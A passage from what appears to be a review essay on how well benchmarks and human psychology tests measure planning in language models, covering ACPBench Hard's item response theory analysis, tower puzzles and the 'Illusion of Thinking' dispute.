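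Warrier and colleagues compared the models' rankings on these tasks with their rankings on four outside benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), TerminalBench (working at a computer's command line), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and AIME (a mathematics competition).

| AutumnBench task | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
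| Planning | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Predicting hidden cells | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Spotting a rule change | 0.26 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.14 |

In the planning row, scores correlate closely with the two benchmarks that involve long practical tasks, and less closely with the two that consist of exam questions. However, the perfect correlation with TerminalBench comes from only three models. If the rankings were unrelated, three models would still fall in the same order on both tests one time in six. Two of the three are from the Gemini 2.5 family, and the third, Claude Opus 4.6, is newer and far ahead on both tests.

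The correlation between planning scores and SWE-bench Verified scores is based on six models, and leaving out the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, lowers it only to 0.82. But scores for predicting hidden cells correlated even more strongly with SWE-bench Verified, so the result is not evidence that planning in particular helps a model fix bugs. Both tasks require learning how an unfamiliar system works, and a generally better model would also do well on all three tests. Warrier and colleagues advise caution because the samples are small.

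Scores on spotting rule changes are the exception to the general pattern, since they correlate weakly or negatively with scores on every benchmark outside AutumnBench. Warrier and colleagues suggest that the task might measure an ability that other benchmarks miss. But the best model scored only 22% on it, so the differences between models may be mostly noise.

### When general scores do not predict agent scores

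The general factor does not always extend to agent benchmarks. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) collected published scores for 12 models on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on agent benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified and simulated customer service. Most correlations between the two groups of benchmarks were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

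Qin and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks cannot measure the planning and response to feedback that agents need. Their comparison exaggerates the gap in two ways. First, the general scores come from base models, which have only learned to predict text, while the agent scores come from the finished versions, whose further training differs between developers. Second, the models had similar scores on the general tests, mostly between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K. This restricts the range, as testing students from only one university would. The contrast with the 156-model study fits the pattern in the invented example, where correlations are high when the models differ widely in quality and low when they are similar.

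A few models, such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, did well on most of the agent benchmarks. Qin and colleagues see this as a possible sign of a general "agentic ability" that includes planning. The high scores could also come from more training on agent tasks.

Qin and colleagues' own benchmark, APTBench, offers a more direct test because it includes several planning tasks for base models. In one, the model chooses the correct plan for setting up software from a list where the wrong plans have missing, extra or out-of-order steps. Another uses the same kind of question for planning a research report. In a third, the model reads a partly finished attempt to fix a bug and picks the next step. APTBench also has non-planning tasks, such as writing a short answer from research an agent has already done.

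The published scores for 14 base models give the following correlations with the software setup task. The last column leaves out the three smallest models, which have three billion parameters or fewer.

| Task compared with planning a software setup | All 14 models | Without the three smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a research report (same kind of question) | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Choosing the next step in fixing a bug | 0.78 | 0.43 |
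| Writing a short research answer (not planning) | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Leaving out three small models nearly halves two of the correlations, so much of the original correlation came from those models doing badly at everything. The setup task correlates no more strongly with the bug-fixing task than with the writing task, even though Qin and colleagues classify bug-fixing, but not writing, as planning. Only the two tasks with the same kind of question still correlate strongly. Both may test a real skill, such as noticing when steps are in an impossible order, or their scores may correlate because the researchers constructed the wrong answers for both in the same way. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.43 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the bug-fixing and setup tasks may have more in common than these figures suggest.

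## Evidence for two abilities inside one planning benchmark

A planning benchmark's total score can combine abilities that improve separately. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such abilities using ACPBench Hard, an IBM benchmark that tests parts of planning separately. They concluded that language models have two planning abilities, and that larger models and longer reasoning improve only one of them.

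The study's data contain more than a single ranking of models from weak to strong. The evidence that the rest is a distinct planning ability is much weaker, partly because the study had few test takers and left out some obvious rival explanations.

### Questions and test takers

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) has 1,040 questions across eight subtasks. Each subtask has 130 questions, ten for each of 13 planning domains, such as delivering packages or running a ferry. The model has to produce its own answer, which a program then checks.

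Huang and colleagues at Monash University tested nine open-weight models. Five were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, two were Gemma 4 models and two were Granite 3.3 models. Each model took the questions under three conditions. It answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, or worked in a scratchpad harness where it could keep files listing the states it had visited, the dead ends and the states still to explore. The analysis treats each combination of model and condition as a separate test taker, for a total of 27.

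### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of models that predict each answer from the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the simplest version,

*p* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is 2 units higher and 12% when it is 2 units lower. METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve, but measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans, while item response theory estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

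This version assumes a single planning ability, so one subtask can differ from another only in how hard it is. Huang and colleagues compared it with models that give each test taker two abilities, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>. In a compensatory model the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other:

*p* = σ(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> − *d*)

where *d* is the question's overall difficulty. In a noncompensatory model, the question has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the test taker has to succeed on both counts:

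*p* = σ(θ<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) × σ(θ<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose a language model has 2 units more of one ability than a question needs and 2 units less of the other. If the surplus compensates for the shortfall, the chance of a correct answer is σ(0), or 0.50. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10.

### One ability or two?

Huang and colleagues chose between the models using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward a close fit to the data and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better on both. Huang and colleagues also hid a fifth of the answers at a time and checked how well each model predicted the hidden answers.

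| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Accuracy on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1,089 | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 2,178 | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, noncompensatory | 2,178 | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 | 86.1% |
| Four abilities, noncompensatory | 4,356 | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 | 86.3% |

The noncompensatory model with two abilities has the best AIC and BIC, but it correctly predicts only 14 more hidden answers per thousand than the one-ability model. It had been fitted to other answers from the same test takers and other answers to the same questions, so this result doesn't show how well it would predict a new language model's answers.

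The BIC result is fragile because it depends on the sample size. BIC's penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the sample size, and the published values imply a sample size of nine, the number of language models. This is defensible because one language model's results under three conditions are not independent. But BIC would favour the one-ability model at any sample size of ten or more, and by more than 1,100 points at 27. AIC, which does not depend on sample size, favours two abilities.

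The compensatory model never had much chance of winning. It adds the same two numbers for every question, so their total works like a single ability. A test taker with abilities of 3 and 1 gets exactly the same predictions as one with abilities of 1 and 3. A fairer version would let some questions depend more on one ability and some on the other:

*p* = σ(*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> − *d*)

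where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are weights that vary by question. Without that comparison, the study gives little reason to think that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

The one-ability model was also a weak alternative because it assumes that all questions have equal discrimination, meaning that they separate strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them, finding that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. If some ACPBench Hard questions barely distinguish strong AI models from weak ones, a one-ability model that allowed for this might fit as well as a two-ability model.

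A simpler analysis does support more than one dimension. Huang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns of variation in the scores. In their original data, the largest pattern accounted for about 62% of the variance and the next for about 25%. The second pattern is probably too large to be explained by chance or small quirks of single subtasks, but the analysis does not show what the additional dimension is.

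### Operational reasoning and structural enumeration

The fitted model gives each subtask an average difficulty on each dimension. The values below come from a later fit with a slightly larger set of models, and zero is the average across subtasks.

| Subtask | What the model has to give | Difficulty, operational | Difficulty, structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now | +1.74 | +1.06 |
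| Validation | The first impossible step in a plan | +1.51 | −1.64 |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal closer | +0.64 | −0.18 |
| Progression | Everything that an action changes | +0.31 | −0.85 |
| Landmarks | A fact that must become true in every successful plan | −0.71 | +0.64 |
| Justification | A plan without its unnecessary steps | −0.81 | −3.17 |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible | −1.11 | +3.63 |
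| Reachability | A fact that can never become true | −1.57 | +0.50 |

Huang and colleagues call one dimension operational reasoning, the ability to judge whether an action is possible and what it would change, and the other structural enumeration, the ability to work out which states are reachable and which facts must be true at some point in every plan. In Blocksworld, a model can tell that block B is free to pick up by checking that nothing is on top of it. But to say that an arrangement of blocks can never occur, it has to make a claim about every sequence of moves.

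The subtasks do not fit this distinction well, although it makes sense in planning theory. Applicability, which the researchers treat as operational, has a higher structural difficulty than either landmarks or reachability. In the original fit its structural difficulty was near zero or negative, so the estimate is not stable. The value may be high because applicability requires a complete list of actions. Kokel and colleagues gave no credit for a list with one action missing or one too many, and calculated that partial credit would have raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 44% to 57%. The structural dimension may therefore partly reflect how well a model produces complete lists.

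The researchers chose the two names after seeing the results. Before fitting anything, they had tagged each subtask with properties such as "requires search", and that tag correlated with structural difficulty at 0.50. Because each tag applies to a whole subtask, the correlation rests on eight cases rather than 1,040. A second tag, for questions that require the model to verify something, correlated at −0.50, but this adds no information because every subtask has exactly one of the two tags. Huang and colleagues treat these correlations as secondary evidence.

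In another check, problems with longer plans tended to be easier on the structural dimension, with a correlation of −0.28. This is evidence against interpreting the dimension as look-ahead, because longer plans should be harder if it measures how far ahead a model can simulate.

### Model size and longer reasoning

Huang and colleagues then estimated how each ability changes with the logarithm of model size and with the way the model answers.

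| Change | Effect on operational reasoning | Effect on structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad harness instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

The paper concludes that scale and longer reasoning help only operational reasoning. The table has no margins of error, and the scratchpad estimates are weak evidence about organised search in general, because some models hardly used the files. A prompt that told models to look for landmarks and reachable states raised the Granite models' scores on structural subtasks by three to five percentage points but did not help Gemma.

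Stronger models can improve at the structural subtasks even if the line for structural enumeration is flat. In a noncompensatory statistical model, a correct answer about landmarks requires both abilities, so the analysis can attribute an improvement on landmarks to operational reasoning. Kokel and colleagues' results for 15 other models show such improvements. The best scores were 37% on reachability and 29% on landmarks among models without built-in reasoning, and 68% and 56% among reasoning models. Most of the 15 models were limited to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so the figures may understate what long reasoning can do.

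Action reachability was the only subtask where scores stayed low, with a top score of 13%. It also has by far the highest structural difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a subtask nearly everyone fails is little help in comparing test-takers' ability. Much of the apparent flatness could come from this subtask.

The few correct answers on action reachability are not good evidence of enumeration either. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers out of 130, nine were "None", meaning that every action could become possible. Four more relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on, or unstacked from, itself. Questions that reward the same narrow trick also violate local independence, an assumption of item response theory. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this means results on two questions are correlated only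 because stronger test takers do better on both. If a model uses the fact about blocks to get several questions right, the analysis can misread those results as evidence of an ability.

### The effect of answer format

An easier predecessor to ACPBench Hard covers seven of the same subtasks with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues compared scores on six subtasks across the formats.

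| Subtask | Free answer | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 93% | 75% | 77% |
| Validation | 71% | 39% | 67% |
| Progression | 72% | 86% | 91% |
| Reachability | 42% | 74% | 90% |
| Landmarks | 22% | 75% | 83% |
| Action reachability | 8% | 70% | 76% |

On action reachability, supplying candidate answers raised accuracy by more than 60 points. Some of that gain comes from guessing, since a model that guesses gets half of the yes/no questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. If we subtract the correct answers that guessing would produce, the gain is still about 44 points for yes/no questions and about 52 for multiple choice.

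In the free-answer format, the model has to search all the actions in the problem for one that can never become possible. When it is given one candidate, it only has to judge that action, and when it is given four options, it can also compare them. Two tests on the same subject and underlying problems can therefore rank two of a model's abilities in opposite orders. In this table, action reachability is the weakest of the six subtasks in the free-answer format, but it is stronger than validation in multiple choice.

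Kokel and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4o, which made more errors in free answers than in yes/no or multiple-choice answers on every subtask except validation. Results can also differ between those two easier formats. In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 reasoning models improved significantly on multiple-choice questions but not notably on yes/no ones.

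Huang and colleagues describe the format effect as independent evidence for their two dimensions, because the subtasks with the highest structural difficulty gain the most from supplied answers. But they estimated structural difficulty from the free answers, so a subtask with very low free-answer scores will tend to be rated as difficult and will also have the most room to improve when answers are supplied. Justification, at 93% with free answers, had little room to improve. The format effect matters a great deal for designing planning tests, but it would look much the same if the models had only one ability.

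### Supplying the enumeration

The most direct evidence comes from a preregistered experiment. If models fail structural questions because they cannot list which facts could become true from the starting state, giving them that list should help. The researchers generated the list with a conventional planning program and added it to the prompt without stating the answer.

With the complete list, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on reachability rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. Its estimated structural ability increased (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.80), while the interval for the change in operational ability included zero. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy rose by 14.7 points. When the researchers gave Gemma a false list, its accuracy fell by 28.5 points, so the models were using the list's contents and not just benefiting from a longer prompt.

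A partial list that covered only facts reachable through short plans reduced Qwen's accuracy to 36.9%. A likely reason is that a fact missing from the list can look unreachable when it only requires a longer plan.

These results are good evidence that enumeration is a real obstacle in reachability questions, but weaker evidence for a general structural ability, because the list hardly helped with the other two structural subtasks. It raised Gemma's accuracy from 57.7% to 59.2% on landmarks and from 7.7% to 8.5% on action reachability. If one missing ability explained the failures on all three subtasks, supplying the list that ability would produce should have helped with all three. Operational ability did not improve, which is unsurprising because a list of everything that could eventually happen is of little use for judging what is possible now.

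Even with the complete list, which reduced the task almost to finding a fact that was not on it, Qwen got 30% of the reachability questions wrong. Performance got worse when the models wrote their own enumeration programs, with Gemma's reachability score falling from 46.9% to 16.9%. Having the models analyse their failures and try again improved both abilities in both models. That result does not fit well with the claim that structural enumeration resists general-purpose help.

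### Twenty-seven test takers and two thousand parameters

The study estimated the winning model's 2,178 parameters from 27 test takers. König, Spoden and Frey give 500 respondents as a typical recommendation for a one-ability model whose items vary in discrimination. Jiang, Wang and Weiss (2016), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters*, simulated questionnaires that measure several traits and found that 500 respondents were enough in most cases, but that a 240-item test needed 1,000. ACPBench Hard has more than four times as many items as that test.

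*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when language models are the test takers, uncertainty in the estimates of the questions' parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of test takers. The paper fitted this rule to samples of 100 or more. If the rule also holds for smaller samples, estimates from 27 test takers are about 4.3 times as uncertain as estimates from 500.

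Huang and colleagues reply that they used the statistical models to compare possible structures, not to measure each question precisely. They also used priors, which pull extreme estimates towards the average. This is a reasonable defence of the averages for whole subtasks, each of which draws on 130 questions. It is a weaker defence of the claim about how abilities differ between AI models, because that claim is based on only nine separate models. Five of those are different sizes of Qwen3.5, and each appears three times.

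None of the models is near the frontier. The largest has 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues accept that structural reasoning might look different in larger systems. There is some reason to expect a difference, because Gemini-3-flash solved nearly all the PlanBench problems La Malfa and colleagues gave it, and a model that rarely fails to find a plan may not have the same trouble with reachability.

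The two dimensions may also partly reflect how the benchmark is built. IBM's researchers divided planning into eight subtasks, each with its own question template and answer format, and an analysis of their questions is likely to reproduce some of those divisions. A second benchmark, AIMS's *PlanBench*, could provide a check. This public dataset from a Stanford lab has question-by-question results for 42 test takers on 11,076 planning items. Fitting the one-ability and two-ability models to it, with varying discrimination, would show whether a second dimension appears when different people have written the questions.

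## Human planning tests given to language models

Some researchers give language models the same tests that psychologists give people. Human norms already exist for these tests, so a model's score can be compared with people's scores. The comparison shows whether the model plans better or worse than a person only if the test measures the same ability in both, and the tower puzzles probably don't. A model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by recalling a famous procedure or fail it by making one slip in a long list of moves, and neither result depends much on looking ahead.

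### Early results on the two towers

Vazquez (2023), in *Artificial Neuropsychology*, asked whether GPT models were developing executive functions. GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 each attempted the three-disc Tower of Hanoi three times. Every solution took seven moves, the minimum, although the oldest model broke a rule once.

The models had probably seen this puzzle in training, so Vazquez also wrote a disguised version with a different rule. A crane moves three filter platforms, weighing 1, 2 and 3, between three holes. A platform breaks the one beneath it only if it is more than twice as heavy, so platform 2 can rest on platform 1, which the Tower of Hanoi would forbid. This allows a five-move shortcut in which the crane puts 1 and then 2 in the middle hole, moves 3 across, then brings over 2 and 1.

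The models tried to use the Tower of Hanoi procedure on a different puzzle. Even with a hint that the puzzle was different, GPT-4 gave four-move answers that broke platforms every time. Five programmers did better, averaging about six moves without breaking any platforms.

Vazquez interpreted these results as the "potential development of still primitive executive functions". Recall is a simpler explanation, because a solver that looked ahead under the new rule should have found the shortcut. Vazquez also treated fast answers as a sign of efficient planning. The models took 8 to 20 seconds on the original puzzle, while the programmers took more than three minutes, but a model's speed depends largely on its hardware and the length of its answer.

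A Tower of London study a year later had contrasting results. Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools*, gave four models a battery of Italian tests that clinicians use to assess functions of the prefrontal lobes. The tests covered abilities including verbal reasoning, inhibition and understanding other people's intentions. For the Tower of London, the researchers described the beads and pegs in words and included one solved example. The models had up to three attempts at each of 12 problems and were scored out of 36, in the same way as in Cunningham and colleagues' study of students.

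GPT-4 scored 8, GPT-3.5 scored 7, Claude 2 scored 2 and Llama 2 scored 0. All four scores were below the first percentile for healthy people, and Loconte and colleagues classed the models' performance as severely impaired. GPT-4 was in the normal range on every other test. Most of the failures came from illegal moves, so the researchers suggest that the models lacked a process for checking moves against the rules. GPT-4 correctly answered all five questions about where the beads and pegs were, so misunderstanding the layout cannot fully explain the failures.

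The human norms are a poor guide here because they come from people who moved real beads and could see the new arrangement after every move. The models had to track the arrangement in text, so an illegal move may have been a tracking error rather than a planning error. The norms caused a more basic problem on the battery's verbal reasoning test, where scores must be adjusted for age and schooling. Models have neither, so the researchers treated each one as a person aged 31 to 45 with more than 15 years of education.

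Taken at face value, the two studies show that GPT-4 plans perfectly on the Tower of Hanoi but is severely impaired on the Tower of London, although psychologists long treated the two puzzles as interchangeable. The simplest explanation is that the standard Tower of Hanoi has one well-known answer, while the goal in the Tower of London changes from problem to problem.

### Strong memory and weak control

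Human tests can also mislead when they measure the abilities that planning draws on. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families five tests of working memory and two of other executive functions. The table gives the range of the models' accuracy.

| Test | What the model has to do | Models | People |
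|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | Can usually repeat about 7 digits |
| Backward digit span | Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | Can usually reverse about 5 digits |
| Operation span | Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | Say whether a symbol matches the one three turns earlier | 67–85% | 75% |
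| Flanker | Respond to the middle letter when the letters around it call for the opposite answer | About 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Find a hidden sorting rule, and notice when it changes | 12–32% | 77% |

People with better working memory tend to do better on other executive tests. The models De Langis and colleagues tested had excellent memory but did badly at ignoring distractions and adapting to new rules. The researchers conclude that weak executive control, rather than poor memory, limits the models' performance.

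The memory scores are less impressive than they look because a model can copy the digits, which stay in its input like the earlier information in Haznitrama and colleagues' box search. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to reverse the digits, which suggests that the forward test measures copying.

The evidence of weak control also depends on how the model answers. Llama-3.1-8B got 47% of the conflicting flanker items right when it answered directly, but a version trained to reason before answering got 91%, so the low score was not a fixed limit on what such a model could ignore. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting, where the best reasoning model got 53%. Most of the original models scored close to 33% when given the same instructions as people, which is about what they would get by picking one of the three rules at random each time.

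All six models were small or already dated, and six is too few to establish how two abilities relate across models. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that abilities correlated in people are also correlated in models. A model that can repeat 50 digits may still lose track of the pieces in a tower puzzle as they move, even though a person who could repeat that many would have a large advantage on the puzzle.

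### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute over a human planning puzzle began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers, at Apple, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, and analysed 25 answers per model at each size. A program checked every move, and an answer counted as correct if it reached the goal without breaking a rule, even if a shorter solution existed.

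Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. According to the revised version of the paper, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs and fell to near zero beyond that. On all four puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest problems, and sometimes worse. They did better on problems of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed on the hardest. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as problems approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their length limit.

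Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Several rebuttals followed within days, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). The most detailed is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Lawsen credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus.

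Lawsen first objected to the length of the answers. A puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, and the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The last two columns of the table show a model's chance of writing the whole list without a mistake if it gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and mistakes are independent.

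| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list | Flawless list at 99% per move | Flawless list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The list of moves for 15 discs needs five times the token limit, so no model could have passed, however well it planned. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs for this reason. But the limit cannot explain a collapse in accuracy at 8 discs, where the list takes up only 4% of the token limit.

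Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit, but argues that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that, with eight discs, the first mistake comes at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early does not explain those mistakes if they were illegal moves rather than places where the list broke off.

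Accumulating slips are a better explanation. As the table shows, a model that got 99% of moves right would go from a respectable score at five discs to near failure at eight, without any change in how it worked. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, removing the randomness from its answers. It still collapsed, slightly earlier, but this does not rule out slips because the most likely token can also be wrong. However, a constant error rate does not fit all the data. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

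The second objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original study included problems with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. The study scored models zero for failing to solve them, so a model that correctly called a problem impossible would have failed.

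Shojaee and colleagues have removed those problems. They point out that most models already fail with three pairs, a solvable problem that takes 11 crossings. That is a good reply, since a list of 11 crossings leaves little opportunity for slips to accumulate.

Lawsen also asked models to answer instead with a function, written in the programming language Lua, that would print the solution for fifteen discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate accuracy reliably. Shojaee and colleagues reply more generally that letting models use code would reveal nothing about their reasoning, because the algorithms for these puzzles are probably in their training data.

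### Recall, transcription and look-ahead

Both sides of the dispute have a point about what the other's version measures. Here is the kind of program that Lawsen asked for, in simplified form:

```
solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print "move disc n from start to goal"
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

These five lines solve the puzzle for three discs or fifteen. They are also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model that writes them may only be recalling them. The Lua result shows that the models knew the procedure, but it doesn't show that they could have worked it out.

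Writing out the moves by hand does not require look-ahead either, because an even simpler procedure produces them. Every other move, starting with the first, shifts the smallest disc, always in the same direction around the three pegs. Its first move is to the goal peg if the number of discs is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. On the turns in between, the solver makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc. Adding discs makes the list of moves longer without making any single step harder, so a failure at eight discs could be due entirely to errors in writing out the moves.

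The Apple study's results support this view. The researchers put the full algorithm in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. If the difficulty had been finding a plan, giving the models one should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the result as a weakness in carrying out logical steps. That weakness matters for long tasks, but it is a weakness in execution, so the result is evidence against calling the test a measure of planning.

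Critics suggested that the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and again found no meaningful improvement. The models therefore seem to have trouble executing a procedure even when it is less well known.

River Crossing is better evidence of a weakness in planning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out a 31-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs it usually went wrong after about four crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. If so, long correct answers to the Tower of Hanoi reflect the puzzle's fame more than a model's ability to plan ahead.

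The models in this dispute all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their collapse at eight discs is a poor guide to current systems. In La Malfa and colleagues' more recent tests, Gemini-3-flash solved nearly all the disguised Blocksworld problems, although GPT-5.4 alone solved far fewer. A current agent that can run code does not need to write out the moves.

### Measurement invariance

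Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that this confusion is to be expected. Psychologists choose a test's questions and check its scoring with a particular group of people, and the test may not work the same way outside that group. Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

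The property at issue is measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in both groups. Formally, a test is invariant if

*F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ)

where *X* is the score, ξ is the ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. Among test takers with the same ability, knowing whether one is a person or a model should therefore not change the score we expect.

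A person and a model can plan equally well and still score differently on a planning test, so the gap between their scores may not show which is the better planner. Suppose both can plan five moves ahead. The model may score lower if it also has to track the puzzle's beads from a written description, or higher if it has memorised the solutions.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personality test. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, is about whether people are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

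This example is suggestive but limited, because the 470 people differed from one another in lasting ways, while the 100 runs came from one model and differed mostly through random sampling. The authors acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. The example also concerns personality, where the correct answer depends on the test taker, while a tower problem has the same correct answers for everyone.

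Researchers could check invariance more directly for the tower puzzles by comparing where people and models make their first errors. Vazquez tested three models and Loconte and colleagues tested four, which is far too few to compare loadings, but even a few models make many errors. In Miyake and colleagues' study, students' first errors on the Tower of Hanoi clustered at moves that temporarily block a peg another disc needs. If models' first errors cluster at the same moves, the puzzle may be difficult for people and models for similar reasons. Errors spread evenly along the list of moves are more likely to be transcription slips.

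### Using human tests without human norms

The tests can still be useful even if the human norms do not carry over to models. Psychologists have spent decades designing pairs of conditions that differ in a single demand, and comparing a model's scores on the two conditions does not require a human norm. When Llama-3.1-8B answered directly, it got 94% of flanker items right when the surrounding letters agreed with the middle one and 47% when they conflicted. The instructions were the same in both conditions, so the drop is good evidence that the surrounding letters interfered, though it does not show that the model has a human-like inhibition process that is failing.

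Sühr and colleagues accept that researchers could recalibrate existing tests for models, and point out that experiments on models can be much better controlled than experiments on people. A researcher can change one detail of a question and ask the same model again, with no memory of the first attempt to affect the second. Vazquez's disguised puzzle similarly showed that the models were applying a familiar procedure to a problem with a shorter solution, which their perfect scores on the original puzzle had hidden.

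Human psychology research can also suggest what to look for in language models. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave models the Stroop task of naming ink colours. Patel told PsyPost that human attention has three separable parts (alerting, orienting and executive control), and that the team wanted to know whether language models have all three.

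According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short word lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also failed almost completely on longer lists. The researchers attribute this to missing executive control, but a long list also makes it easier to lose one's place, as extra discs do in the Tower of Hanoi. The drop is evidence about inhibition only to the extent that it is larger than the drop on equally long lists in which every word matches its colour.

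## Experiments that change one demand of a planning task

Correlations show which scores rise and fall together, but not why. To find out why, researchers can change one other demand of a task while keeping the plan that solves it the same, and see whether the score changes. If it changes a lot, the score was measuring that demand as well as planning, a problem called task impurity.

These experiments and close comparisons suggest that people's Tower of London scores depend on spatial memory, that renaming actions can sharply lower a language model's score, and that agents often fail to carry out plans they have just written.

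A score that stays the same is harder to interpret. The problems may be so easy or so hard that no change to the task would affect the score, or this change may have been too small to matter. A drop in score also needs careful interpretation, because a change to the task can disrupt planning without changing the plan required. For example, confusing instructions take up memory that a person would otherwise use to look ahead.

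Researchers can also remove a demand. Huang and colleagues did this by giving models a list of reachable facts, and the Apple researchers by putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt.

### Spatial and verbal memory in the Tower of London

One way to change a demand is to have people solve tower problems while doing a second task that uses one part of working memory, such as repeating a word aloud, which occupies the inner voice. The balls, pegs and solutions stay the same, so a drop in the score suggests that solving the puzzle relies on that part of working memory.

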